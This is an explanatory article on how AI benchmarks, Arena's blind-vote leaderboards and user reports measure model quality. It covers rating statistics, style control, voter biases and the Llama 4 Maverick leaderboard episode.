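# Do AI benchmarks and blind-preference leaderboards track what users experience as improvement?

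## What benchmarks, blind votes and user reports each measure

New large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come out faster than most people can try them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models on more than thirty days in September and October 2026. People therefore rely on three kinds of evidence to judge whether a new model is better than the last one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring how a model does on them. A blind vote is a person's choice between two models' answers before seeing the models' names, and a preference leaderboard ranks models from many such votes. User reports are what people say about a model after working with it, mostly in forum posts, reviews and complaints.

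The three sometimes give conflicting verdicts on the same release. One reason is fairly dull: they record different things.

| | Benchmark | Blind vote | User report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fixed in advance, the same for every model | Whatever the voter types | The user's own work |
| Length of use | One question or one set task | Usually a single exchange | Anything up to months |
| Judge | An answer key, a program or another model | The person who wrote the prompt | The user |
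| Does the judge know the model's name? | Irrelevant to an answer key | No | Yes |
| Verdict | Right or wrong, or a grade | Mostly which answer is better | Mostly whether the product is good enough |

### The three instruments

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks by whether their questions are static or fresh, and whether they are scored against known correct answers or by human preference. The most common kind has static questions and known answers. These tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them, but they leave out open-ended work, which has no single correct answer. Questions that stay public long enough can also end up in a model's training data.

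*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then tested the chatbots on 20 benchmarks. One benchmark had 12,032 questions. Another, the mathematics competition AIME 2026, had only 30, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 percentage points. Another language model marked the answers on nine of the 20. The paper also gives each chatbot a benchmark index, a single number that combines scores from several benchmarks. To calculate it, the researchers rescaled each score so that the starting model was at 0 and NVIDIA's own finished version was at 100, then took the median over 12 tests. They left four other capability tests out of the index because NVIDIA's version was not far enough ahead of the starting model on them for the rescaling to make sense.

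Between two rounds of training, one of the chatbots lost 18 points on this index, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs read. A person reading the same answers might have noticed little difference. A benchmark's results depend on its scoring rule as well as its questions, and a bad rule can just as easily hide an improvement. On its leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), Arena used to score "steerability" by checking whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena rewrote the rule at the end of September 2026.

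Arena is the main source of blind votes. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes four voting buttons: one for each model, one for a tie, and one for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site draws new models after each vote, and votes in its side-by-side mode, where visitors pick the models by name, don't count toward the leaderboard.

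Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare answers because they saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard, and picking the better of two answers doesn't require one. The conversations in their data up to January 2024 were short, averaging 1.3 turns, and the average answer was 269 tokens (word fragments), or perhaps 200 English words.

LMArena has argued that the setup resists gaming because voters are unpaid and around 70 percent of each month's prompts are new. That is an advantage over a published test. Arena now counts more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users, but these users chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, so they may not be typical even in such large numbers.

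User reports are far less structured. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025. They filtered 28,058 posts and 348,231 comments down to 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. A language model then sorted the problems users described into seven categories of risk, and its labels matched those of human coders on 87 percent of a 200-item sample. Complaints about validity and reliability, such as wrong or invented answers, were the most frequent.

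Nobody asked these people for their opinion, so they wrote about what mattered to them, which is a strength. But their posts can't show what share of users had a problem. A thousand complaints could come from a tiny fraction of users or from a tenth of them, and satisfied users have little reason to post. The researchers also collected top-ranking posts, which gives more weight to what other readers chose to promote. Each post had to mention a chatbot by name, so its writer knew the brand and very likely its price and reputation.

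Users can, however, find out things that a blind voter never will, such as whether the code still ran a week later or whether the model had stopped following an instruction by the fortieth message.

### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength and predicts every contest from the difference between two strengths. On the Elo scale, which chess players use, the prediction is

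P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. A gap of zero gives 50 percent. A gap of 400 gives 10/11, or ten-to-one odds. For 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 64 percent. For 20 points, 10^(−0.05) is 0.891, and the chance of winning is 53 percent.

The software calculates the ratings by finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of how often the site showed that pair, so that pairs shown often do not dominate. The current version includes style control, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

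A 20-point lead can decide which model tops the leaderboard, but one person comparing the two models could easily miss it. If that person puts twenty questions to both and picks the better answer each time, the stronger model should win an average of 10.6, compared with 10 for an equal model. Chance alone typically moves the count by about two in either direction. If every comparison has a winner, the weaker model comes out ahead in 31 percent of such trials and ties in another 17 percent. It would take roughly 1,200 comparisons for the stronger model's 53 percent share to be two standard errors above an even split. With a 100-point lead, the stronger model wins a majority of the twenty about 86 percent of the time, and most people would notice the difference.

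So a new model can be ahead, on solid statistical evidence, by an amount that no individual user could detect. This is a common situation near the top of the table. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, report that on 4 May 2026 only 50 points separated the first model on Arena from the fiftieth. By the formula, the leader would beat number fifty 57 percent of the time. (The paper puts the figure at 53 percent, which fits a gap of about 20 points.)

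Ranks are also less certain than they look. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst places a model could hold given the confidence intervals around all the ratings. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a post that introduced the open-source code behind the leaderboards, gives an example from votes released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points, and a preview version of the same model comes second with 1,098, with a confidence interval of 1,082 to 1,114. The preview version could rank anywhere from second to sixth among the ten models in the example.

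The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so it makes the same prediction for models rated 1,500 and 1,400 as for models rated 1,100 and 1,000. Adding a constant to every rating changes no prediction, so someone has to choose the zero point. Chen and colleagues set one OpenAI model from June 2023 to 1,000, while Huang and colleagues set the average of their competitors to 1,000. With an average fixed at 1,000, an unchanged model's rating drops whenever stronger rivals join. More importantly, if every model on the site became weaker by the same amount, no rating would change.

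### What a rating leaves out

Three of Arena's four buttons record a relative judgment of how two answers compare, while the fourth, "both are bad", records an absolute judgment that neither answer is good enough.

Chen and colleagues describe this with a simple mathematical model. A voter perceives the two answers as having quality *q*A and *q*B, and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold *r*. If neither answer reaches *r*, the voter chooses "both are bad". Otherwise the voter picks the answer with the higher quality. A higher threshold can therefore produce more "both are bad" votes without changing the order of the two AI models.

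Most rating methods lose this information. Suppose a tie or a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each side, and 100 people vote on the same pair in two different months.

| | A is better | B is better | Tie | Both are bad | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 + 5 + 5 = 60% |
| Second month | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 30 + 5 + 25 = 60% |

A score of 60 percent corresponds to a gap of 400 × log10(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points, in both months. The leaderboard therefore looks the same even though rejections have risen from one vote in ten to one in two.

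Arena probably still counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, though the best recent evidence is indirect and comes from outside the company. Arena's FAQ names the Bradley–Terry model but gives no value for these votes. Huang and colleagues, who say they fit their ratings as Arena's leaderboard does, give each side half a win for a tie or a "both are bad" vote. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a similar system for rating AI agents, does the same for its "both unacceptable" label because the label describes quality and expresses no preference between the two sides.

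Other researchers handle "both are bad" votes differently, which changes the scores. Moondra and colleagues discard them. In the example, that would give A 61 percent in the first month and 70 percent in the second, when half the voters rejected both answers. A's lead would nearly double, from 79 points to 147. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of Arena votes, codes "both are bad" as zero, the same as a loss. A's average would then fall from 55 percent to 35. Of the three conventions, only this one reflects the voters' unhappiness, because it lets both models lose the same vote.

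How a leaderboard counts ties and "both are bad" votes may matter little for the ranking alone. When Chen and colleagues recomputed their ratings from decisive votes only, the new ratings correlated with the old at 0.999. But in their log of 1.8 million Arena battles from 2023 and 2024, 18.7 percent of votes were ties and 17.0 percent were "both are bad".

A draw also may not show that two models are equally strong, since both may answer an easy question correctly, such as naming the capital of France, even if one is stronger. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena data in which draws made up 30 to 40 percent of votes. Draws were about 37 percent more likely on very easy questions and 35 percent more likely on highly objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. When the rating systems ignored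 draws, their predictions of later votes improved by a relative 1 to 3 percent on most measures, even though draws were still among the outcomes being predicted.

One recent change shifts the mix further towards relative judgment. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn ones. Since 12 May those votes count towards the leaderboards. They arrive with earlier conversation attached and lean towards longer and harder prompts, which brings them closer to ordinary use. But Arena drops the cases where the visitor skips the vote, so each one that counts is a plain choice of A or B. (The new votes favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one in the earlier conversation. Arena corrects for both in the fit.)

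### What users call "the model"

A user who says "Claude got worse" is describing a product with several layers, and a fault in any layer feels much the same to them.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A frozen model is a version whose weights stay fixed, such as a dated snapshot or a published set of weights. Many familiar model names are aliases, which the company can switch to a newer version at any time. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the alias chatgpt-4o-latest risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 of the 129 models in the data they used because those names might refer to a changing model.

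A model's results depend on its weights and also on the hardware and software that serve it. The same model can produce different results on two hosts, so Arena has at times listed each host's version as a separate competitor. It did this in September 2025 with versions of ByteDance's image generator Seedream 4 that ran on another company's platform. Some entries are compressed copies that store each weight in about four bits to save memory.

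The harness is the software around the model: its system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see), memory handling, tools and default settings. Arena's coding leaderboard has a separate entry for GPT-5.5 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Arena also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, high and maximum effort, where effort is how much work the model does before it answers. A company that lowers the default effort changes what most of its customers get, even if the model's weights stay the same.

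The last factor is usage limits, which cap how much a subscriber can do before the service stops or switches to a smaller model. A tighter cap makes a product worse for the people who hit it but doesn't affect benchmark scores or blind votes.

A frozen model can still behave differently over time if the upper layers change. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this by tracking the length of answers from 40 frozen models, controlling for the opponent, the language and the length of the prompt. Only eight passed their test for stable length. Answers from Llama 3 70B grew by 5.9 percent a month between April and August 2024, even though Meta had published its weights and could not alter them afterwards. A new system prompt or output limit could have caused this, but so could a shift in what people were asking, so a change in length is only a hint that the upper layers changed.

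Benchmarks, blind votes and user reports each cover a different part of this stack. A benchmark usually tests the weights under settings the tester chose, while an Arena vote tests them through Arena's interface. A user's report covers the whole product on that person's plan in that week, so only it would reflect a bad change to the memory feature of a company's app.

### Two kinds of complaint

A perceived regression is a report by users that a model or product has become worse, whether or not it has. Users may mean that a new version is worse than the one it replaced, or that the same version has declined since its release.

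The first claim is easier to check, as long as the old version is still running. A tester can run the same benchmark on both versions or have people vote blind between them. The company can also run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. The answer may well depend on the task, since a new version can be better at code but worse at conversation.

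Testing the second claim requires measurements of one frozen version at several dates, ideally through the same product that users are complaining about. Companies have such records more often than their customers do. Launch-day benchmark scores don't help because they were recorded before anything went wrong, and rerunning the benchmarks through the developer interface will miss a fault in the app.

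Users often can't tell whether a model has been replaced or the same model has got worse. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's underlying model and found large differences in behaviour. Subscribers saw one product under one name, so any decline looked like the same model getting worse when the model had in fact been replaced. People also make the opposite mistake, suspecting a secret new model when the cause is a server fault or a changed default. Sometimes the change is in the users, as when Arena's voters grew steadily harsher towards models that had not changed.

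## How far Arena rankings agree with benchmarks, experts and usage

Arena rankings mostly agree with standard benchmarks on which models are strong and which are weak, but much less on the order of the top models. The level of agreement also depends a lot on the kind of work people are voting on.

### Votes beside a benchmark index

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released a version of its benchmark index that combines nine tests. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each make up a quarter of the score. The table lists the index scores next to Arena ratings for 16–22 November from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's leaderboards by the Chinese technology site IT之家. One column covers Arena's separate web development leaderboard, where people ask for a website or an app and vote on the two results. The index score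 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which came out a day after the other index scores.

| Model | Index score | Text rating | Web development rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 1527 | 1769 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 1506 | 1819 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 1501 or lower | 1764 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | – | 1743 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 1520 | 1743 or lower |
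| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 1482 | 1683 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | – | 1658 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 1482 | – |

In September, Arena added GPT-6 Astra to its text leaderboard and Gemini 4 Argon to its web leaderboard. Neither model was in the top ten of that leaderboard in November, so the table gives the tenth-placed model's rating as an upper limit on theirs.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. For *n* models, with *d* the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

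ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Among the five models with exact text ratings, only Opus 5.5 and Argon swap places between the index and the Arena leaderboard, so Σd² is 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. Adding GPT-6 Astra, which is third on the index but at best fourth of six on Arena, lowers the correlation to between 0.54 and 0.83, depending on its exact Arena place. On web development, the correlation is 0.94 for the six models with exact ratings and between 0.86 and 0.96 when Argon is added.

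These samples are tiny and fairly easy to rank, since DeepSeek and GLM are so far behind on the index that almost any sensible method would put them last. Five models in random order would reach 0.90 or more about one time in 24. The effort settings also differ. The text entry for Opus 5.5 runs at high effort, while its index score is for maximum effort, and it scores only 35 at low effort. Still, votes on websites come strikingly close to reproducing the order of an index that is half science and general knowledge.

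The gaps between models differ between the text and web development rankings even more than the order does. On text, Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 24 points, so it would win about 53 percent of votes between them. On web development, it leads by 136 points and would win 69 percent, though part of the difference may come from Opus 5.5 running at maximum effort there. The top thirty models on text are all within 45 points of each other.

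A likely reason is that many models can now answer an everyday question well enough for the person who asked it, so voters choose by taste. Failures in web development, such as a button that does nothing, are harder to overlook. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, voters on web development also see the applications that contain errors, so a model's failures count against it.

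### The largest disagreements

GPT-6 Astra is especially strong at science, which makes up a quarter of the index. When the index came out, the model led on both science tests. It solved 72 percent of a set of research-level physics problems and completed 63 percent of a set of research tasks in a command-line terminal, though Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on the terminal tasks a day later. Few Arena visitors ask for this kind of work, and fewer could tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the model's strength in science may earn it hardly any votes.

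Gemini 4 Argon has the opposite profile. It is second on Arena's text leaderboard but eight points behind Opus 5.5 on the index. It appears to be weak on long projects. On a test of office work that spans weeks and thousands of files, it has an Elo score of 1,483, against 1,609 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1,678 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Argon easily beats on the text leaderboard.

The same split appeared in the summer. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Claude Opus 5 first on the index, followed by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the week to 2 August, IT之家 reported that Opus 5 was first on web development but outside the top five on text, where the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were near the top.

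Opus 4.6 was still eighth on Arena's text leaderboard in November, with 1,503 points. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May, was 27th with 1,482, as IT之家 reported for 9–15 November. Anthropic built Opus 4.8 mainly for coding agents and multi-step reasoning, so voters who only chat with it may never use the abilities that improved. People who use Claude only for conversation and people who use it to write software could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the newer model is better.

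A low correlation with an index does not necessarily mean the voters judged badly, because the indexes also rank models differently from one another. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points below Claude Fable 5.1 in early September, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's index had Astra ahead, 166 to 164. According to Lee, Astra set a record on the mathematics tests and trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering, so which model ranks higher depends on how much of each an index contains.

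By late October, Artificial Analysis had changed its mix of tests and ranked Astra second, with Fable 5.1 no higher than fourth. The change also widened the best model's lead over the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) test models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first and call Gemini 4 Neon "overrated", although it was third on Arena's text leaderboard that week.

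### Crowds and experts

For their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues tested Arena's voters by having experts judge the same pairs of answers, and concluded that the two groups agreed well. That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models of early 2024 made cruder mistakes, many of which an amateur could spot. As models improve, their remaining errors are more likely to be ones that only a specialist would catch.

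Arena's more recent response is an Expert leaderboard, which it says shows how models do on prompts that expert contributors wrote. Other filters select prompts from particular occupations. These rankings are useful to people who work in those fields, but they are still based on preference, and an expert who writes a hard question may not check every line of both answers.

Filtering the leaderboard by subject also changes the rankings less than one might hope. IT之家 reported that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were tied at 1,552 points on the text leaderboard's coding filter in early September, with Fable 5 at 1,551. Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 were also the top two on the overall text leaderboard that week. Voters who read code in a chat window hardly separated these models, while voters who could see a website run drew much larger distinctions between the models they compared. This suggests that the topic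 matters less than whether voters can see if the work succeeded.

Arena's overall ranking is an average over whatever its visitors ask. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30 percent of prompts concerned programming and software. One question, how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", appeared 205 times with small variations. The models' order changed from topic to topic.

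Different groups of users ask about different topics. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's blind-vote site, which schools and universities use widely. Science, technology and education make up 32 percent of its topics. The site's creators call their ranking indicative and say it reflects what users prefer rather than how well models do particular tasks.

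### How style control works

People tend to like long answers with headings and bullet points, so a company could gain votes by making its model write this way, without making it any more capable. LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in August 2024 to deal with this (LMSYS, 2024).

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote from the two models' strengths alone. Style control adds four more terms, one for each difference between the two answers that the software can count:

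log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in headings) + w₃ × (difference in bold text) + w₄ × (difference in list items)

The software estimates the four weights and the models' strengths together. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths would predict, w₁ is positive. The leaderboard then ranks the models by strength alone, as if all answers had the same length and formatting.

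If A beats B in 60 percent of votes, the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, which is about 70 rating points. If A also usually writes longer answers with more headings, and that difference is worth 0.2 under the weights, subtracting it leaves 0.205, or about 36 points, and A's predicted share of the votes falls to 55 percent. The software can estimate the weights because each model's style varies from answer to answer. A sometimes gives a short, plain answer, and the votes on those answers show how well it does without the extra length.

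Arena's newer corrections for left-hand and same-company bias are also extra terms in this equation.

After the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest for first place on LMSYS's set of hard prompts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Claude and Llama had evidently been losing votes to models with showier answers.

But style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. The blog post *chatbot arena analysis* points out that a model may be both smarter and wordier than its rival, which makes it hard to tell whether intelligence or length won the vote. Comparing a model's long answers with its own short ones only partly separates the two. An answer may be longer because it includes a warning or a worked example that the user needed, and style control will count that benefit as style. If a new model improves mainly by explaining things more fully, the adjusted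 rating could miss much of the improvement.

The method also doesn't account for whether a statement is true, because these four terms measure only length and formatting.

### DSArena: when good charts and correct analysis conflict

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind-vote site for data analysis that shows more closely what voters reward. Users uploaded their own data with a task and chose one model. The site picked a second model, ran both, and showed the two reports in random order without naming the models. The work was much more substantial than a chat reply, with runs averaging 12 minutes and reports averaging 13 pages.

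Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first with 1,858 points and won 88.5 percent of its comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol was second with 1,725 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash third with 1,640. The top two were in the same order on Artificial Analysis's index that summer, which further supports the idea that votes follow capability when people are doing real work. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished last, winning 14.5 percent of its comparisons, but it ran at a low reasoning setting while the GPT models ran at a high one.

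Users could tick reasons for their choice. Among those who did, 61 percent said the winning report was more complete, 48 percent said it was more accurate, and 32 percent said it had better charts. Opus 5 led among votes for completeness and charts, while GPT-5.6 Sol led among votes for accuracy.

Sun and colleagues then ran a regression much like style control, with nine measurable features of each report and the process that produced it. The report with more words won 68 percent of the time, but word count had no clear effect once the regression accounted for the models' strengths and the other eight features. Figures and tables did have a clear effect, and a report with one standard deviation more figures than its rival had 1.68 times the odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 63 percent. Some of those figures were surely decoration and others will have been extra analysis,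 but counting them can't separate the two.

The researchers also gave 500 of the comparisons to three AI judges, which agreed with the human vote about two-thirds of the time. In 37 cases, the judges rated one report higher for its figures and the other higher for correctness. Two of the judges chose the report rated more correct in 78 percent of these cases, and the third did in 68 percent. The human users chose it in 15 of the 37 (40.5 percent).

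In one case, about survival analysis (the study of the time until an event such as death), the user preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other one. Two said they chose it because it properly handled subjects whose outcome was still unknown when the study ended, and because it did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

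This is the most direct evidence that presentation can beat correctness, but it is weaker than it looks. The judges decided which report was more correct, so they had a built-in advantage over the humans. With only 37 cases, the true human figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 56 percent, so people may have been choosing about evenly. Also, the report with more pages won 69 percent of the human votes in the sample of 500 but only 50 percent in the full data, a difference too large to be chance if the sample was random.

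The choice of judge affects the ranking. On the same 500 comparisons, the rankings from the three AI judges correlated with the human ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64. A benchmark graded by an AI model could therefore disagree with a blind vote even if both used the same tasks and answers.

### Surge AI's case against the voters

Surge AI says that Arena's voters skim answers for two seconds and click on whatever looks impressive, so that long answers, bold headings and emojis win even when the content is false. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them.

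In one of Surge's examples, the voter preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. In another, an answer that was wrong about when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz* beat a correct one. Surge's main example is a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for the leaderboard.

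Surge has a commercial interest here, since it sells evaluation work that competes with Arena's. It also makes GDP.pdf, a document-reading test that Artificial Analysis added to its index in September. LMArena has said that its voters include specialists "you can't hire through labeling firms", and Surge is such a firm. Neither company is a neutral judge of the other, so the evidence is a better guide than their claims about each other.

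How bad the 52 percent disagreement is depends on the options that Surge's staff had. If they could choose only A or B, they would have disagreed with random votes half the time, so Arena's voters did no better than chance. If they could also call a tie, 52 percent would be better than chance, though still poor. In the votes that Jung and colleagues studied, 35.8 percent went to A, 36.7 percent to B, and 27.5 percent were ties or "both are bad". Two people who picked at random in those proportions would disagree 66 percent of the time.

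Some votes are careless. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and in 79 percent of these cases the voter still picked a winner. Such prompts are less than 1 percent of the data, however, and random votes do limited harm to a ranking. If 70 percent of attentive voters prefer A and half of all voters click at random, A still wins 60 percent of the votes, though its lead shrinks from 147 rating points to 70. Random voting may partly explain why the text ratings are so close together.

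A bias that voters share is more serious because more votes won't average it out. Surge is at least partly right about this. LMSYS would have had little reason to develop style control if formatting made no difference, and DSArena users clearly liked figures and tables. The evidence on length is more mixed, since word count had no clear effect of its own on DSArena. The original style control does not include emojis among its four features, although LMArena says it has also worked on controlling for sentiment.

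Surge's argument is strongest for factual questions, where a wrong answer can look as good as a right one and the voter asked because they didn't know the answer. Its broader claim that the leaderboard is worthless is hard to reconcile with the web development results. If people rewarded only looks, a weak model that produces attractive designs would do especially well on websites. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are far behind the leaders there, as they are on the index.

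### What usage can add

How people respond to a model's work could be better evidence than a vote. Arena's agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, uses such signals, including whether people download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or make the agent try again.

In the week of 23–29 November, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2 first on that leaderboard with a net score of 27.4 percent and Opus 5.5 second with 19.1 percent. Fable 5.2 was also first on web development but only eighth on text. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 first on a related Arena index of agent sessions, Gemini 4 Neon second, Carbon fourth and Argon eleventh. On text, the order of these four was Carbon, Argon, Neon, Fable 5.2. At least among the leading models, a good text rating was a poor guide to how agent sessions went.

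These are still people on a site for comparing models, and there is little evidence that the wider market follows Arena's rankings. The usual measures of the market would also be hard to interpret. Token share, which is a model's share of all the text that a group of models processes, depends heavily on price. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 per million tokens of input and $0.60 per million of output, while Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A company that sorts millions of emails may well choose DeepSeek even if all its staff prefer Fable.

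Token share can also fall because a model has improved. In the Codex harness, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra needed a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored two points higher. If every customer switched to Astra and did the same amount of work, OpenAI's token count for that work would fall by two-thirds, but its revenue would hardly change because Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token.

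Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, can depend on things other than whether users think the latest version is better. People may stay out of habit, because their employer has a contract, because their past conversations are in one app, or because they have learned how to phrase things for a particular model. Some grow attached to a model, as OpenAI discovered when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Others leave because they ran out of money or finished their project.

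Usage is most informative when price and convenience are equal. Google lists Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at the same price, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If customers could use both in the same app and neither was the default, the share who chose Carbon and kept using it would be good evidence of whether they found it better for their own work.

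## Llama 4 Maverick: a high rank for a model users did not get

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. In the announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and reported an Arena rating of 1417. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released.

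That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first attributed this rank to the model people could download, then added a correction explaining that he had missed Meta's wording.

People who tried the released Maverick soon noticed that it differed from the version on Arena. Its answers lacked that version's expressive tone and emojis, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena published more than 2,000 battle results so that anyone could compare. Arena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on Arena was a custom model built to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena promised to change the rules and add the released version.

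That version was in 32nd place on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long-context tasks* (2025). It was 35th by the time the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in late April.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta first said it had been experimenting. Zuckerberg told Patel, in remarks that Willison reproduced, that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He concluded that many of these benchmarks are easy to game and that Meta should go mainly by what people say and do in its products. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different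 models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

The released model was better than a thirty-place fall suggests. The Decoder pointed out that score differences were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude Sonnet 3.7, which many people used and liked. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the released model as 15th of the 101 models then tracked on an independent benchmark index.

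Arena later extended style control to examine how much tone and emojis affect votes. It counted emojis and had one of Google's models label the tone of each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. After this adjustment, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, the same win rate as a model with a 100-point lead. Arena warns that tone may not account for all of this difference, but even a third of that lead would be large near the top of the leaderboard.

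Visitors liked the experimental version, which was chatty and enthusiastic, and their votes may have been sincere. The problem was that people took its rank as information about a different model with nearly the same name.

### Private testing before a release

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. They say in the paper that they started the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones.

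They combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard statistics on 243 models from 42 developers. (Against those 243, the released Maverick's 32nd place is in the top seventh or so, much like its 15th of 101 on Epoch's index. Blind votes and benchmarks seem to have roughly agreed about the model that people received.)

Arena's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers wrote a script that collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. The script asked the anonymous models what they were called and which company had trained them. It found 27 private models that named Meta, ten that named Google and seven that named Amazon. Another 16 from Meta appeared on the leaderboard for images, bringing Meta's total to 43.

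Models can be wrong about who trained them, and the evidence ranges from 73 answers for one of Meta's variants to a single answer for another. However, LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply. A bigger limitation is that the researchers never saw the private ratings, so they could show that Meta had 27 chances to find out what voters liked, but not how it used the results.

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days in the sample, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34 percent of battles, while Allen AI, a non-profit lab, never got above about 3 percent. Chance alone can't explain a gap this large, but these figures exaggerate it somewhat. Each is a company's highest daily figure, from samples of 100 to 200 battles, and a company with many models has more chances of an unusually high day.

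More battles make a model's rating more precise and give the company more data to learn from, though they don't directly raise the rating. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends it. Developers whose models ran elsewhere could ask for 20 percent of the data on their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent.

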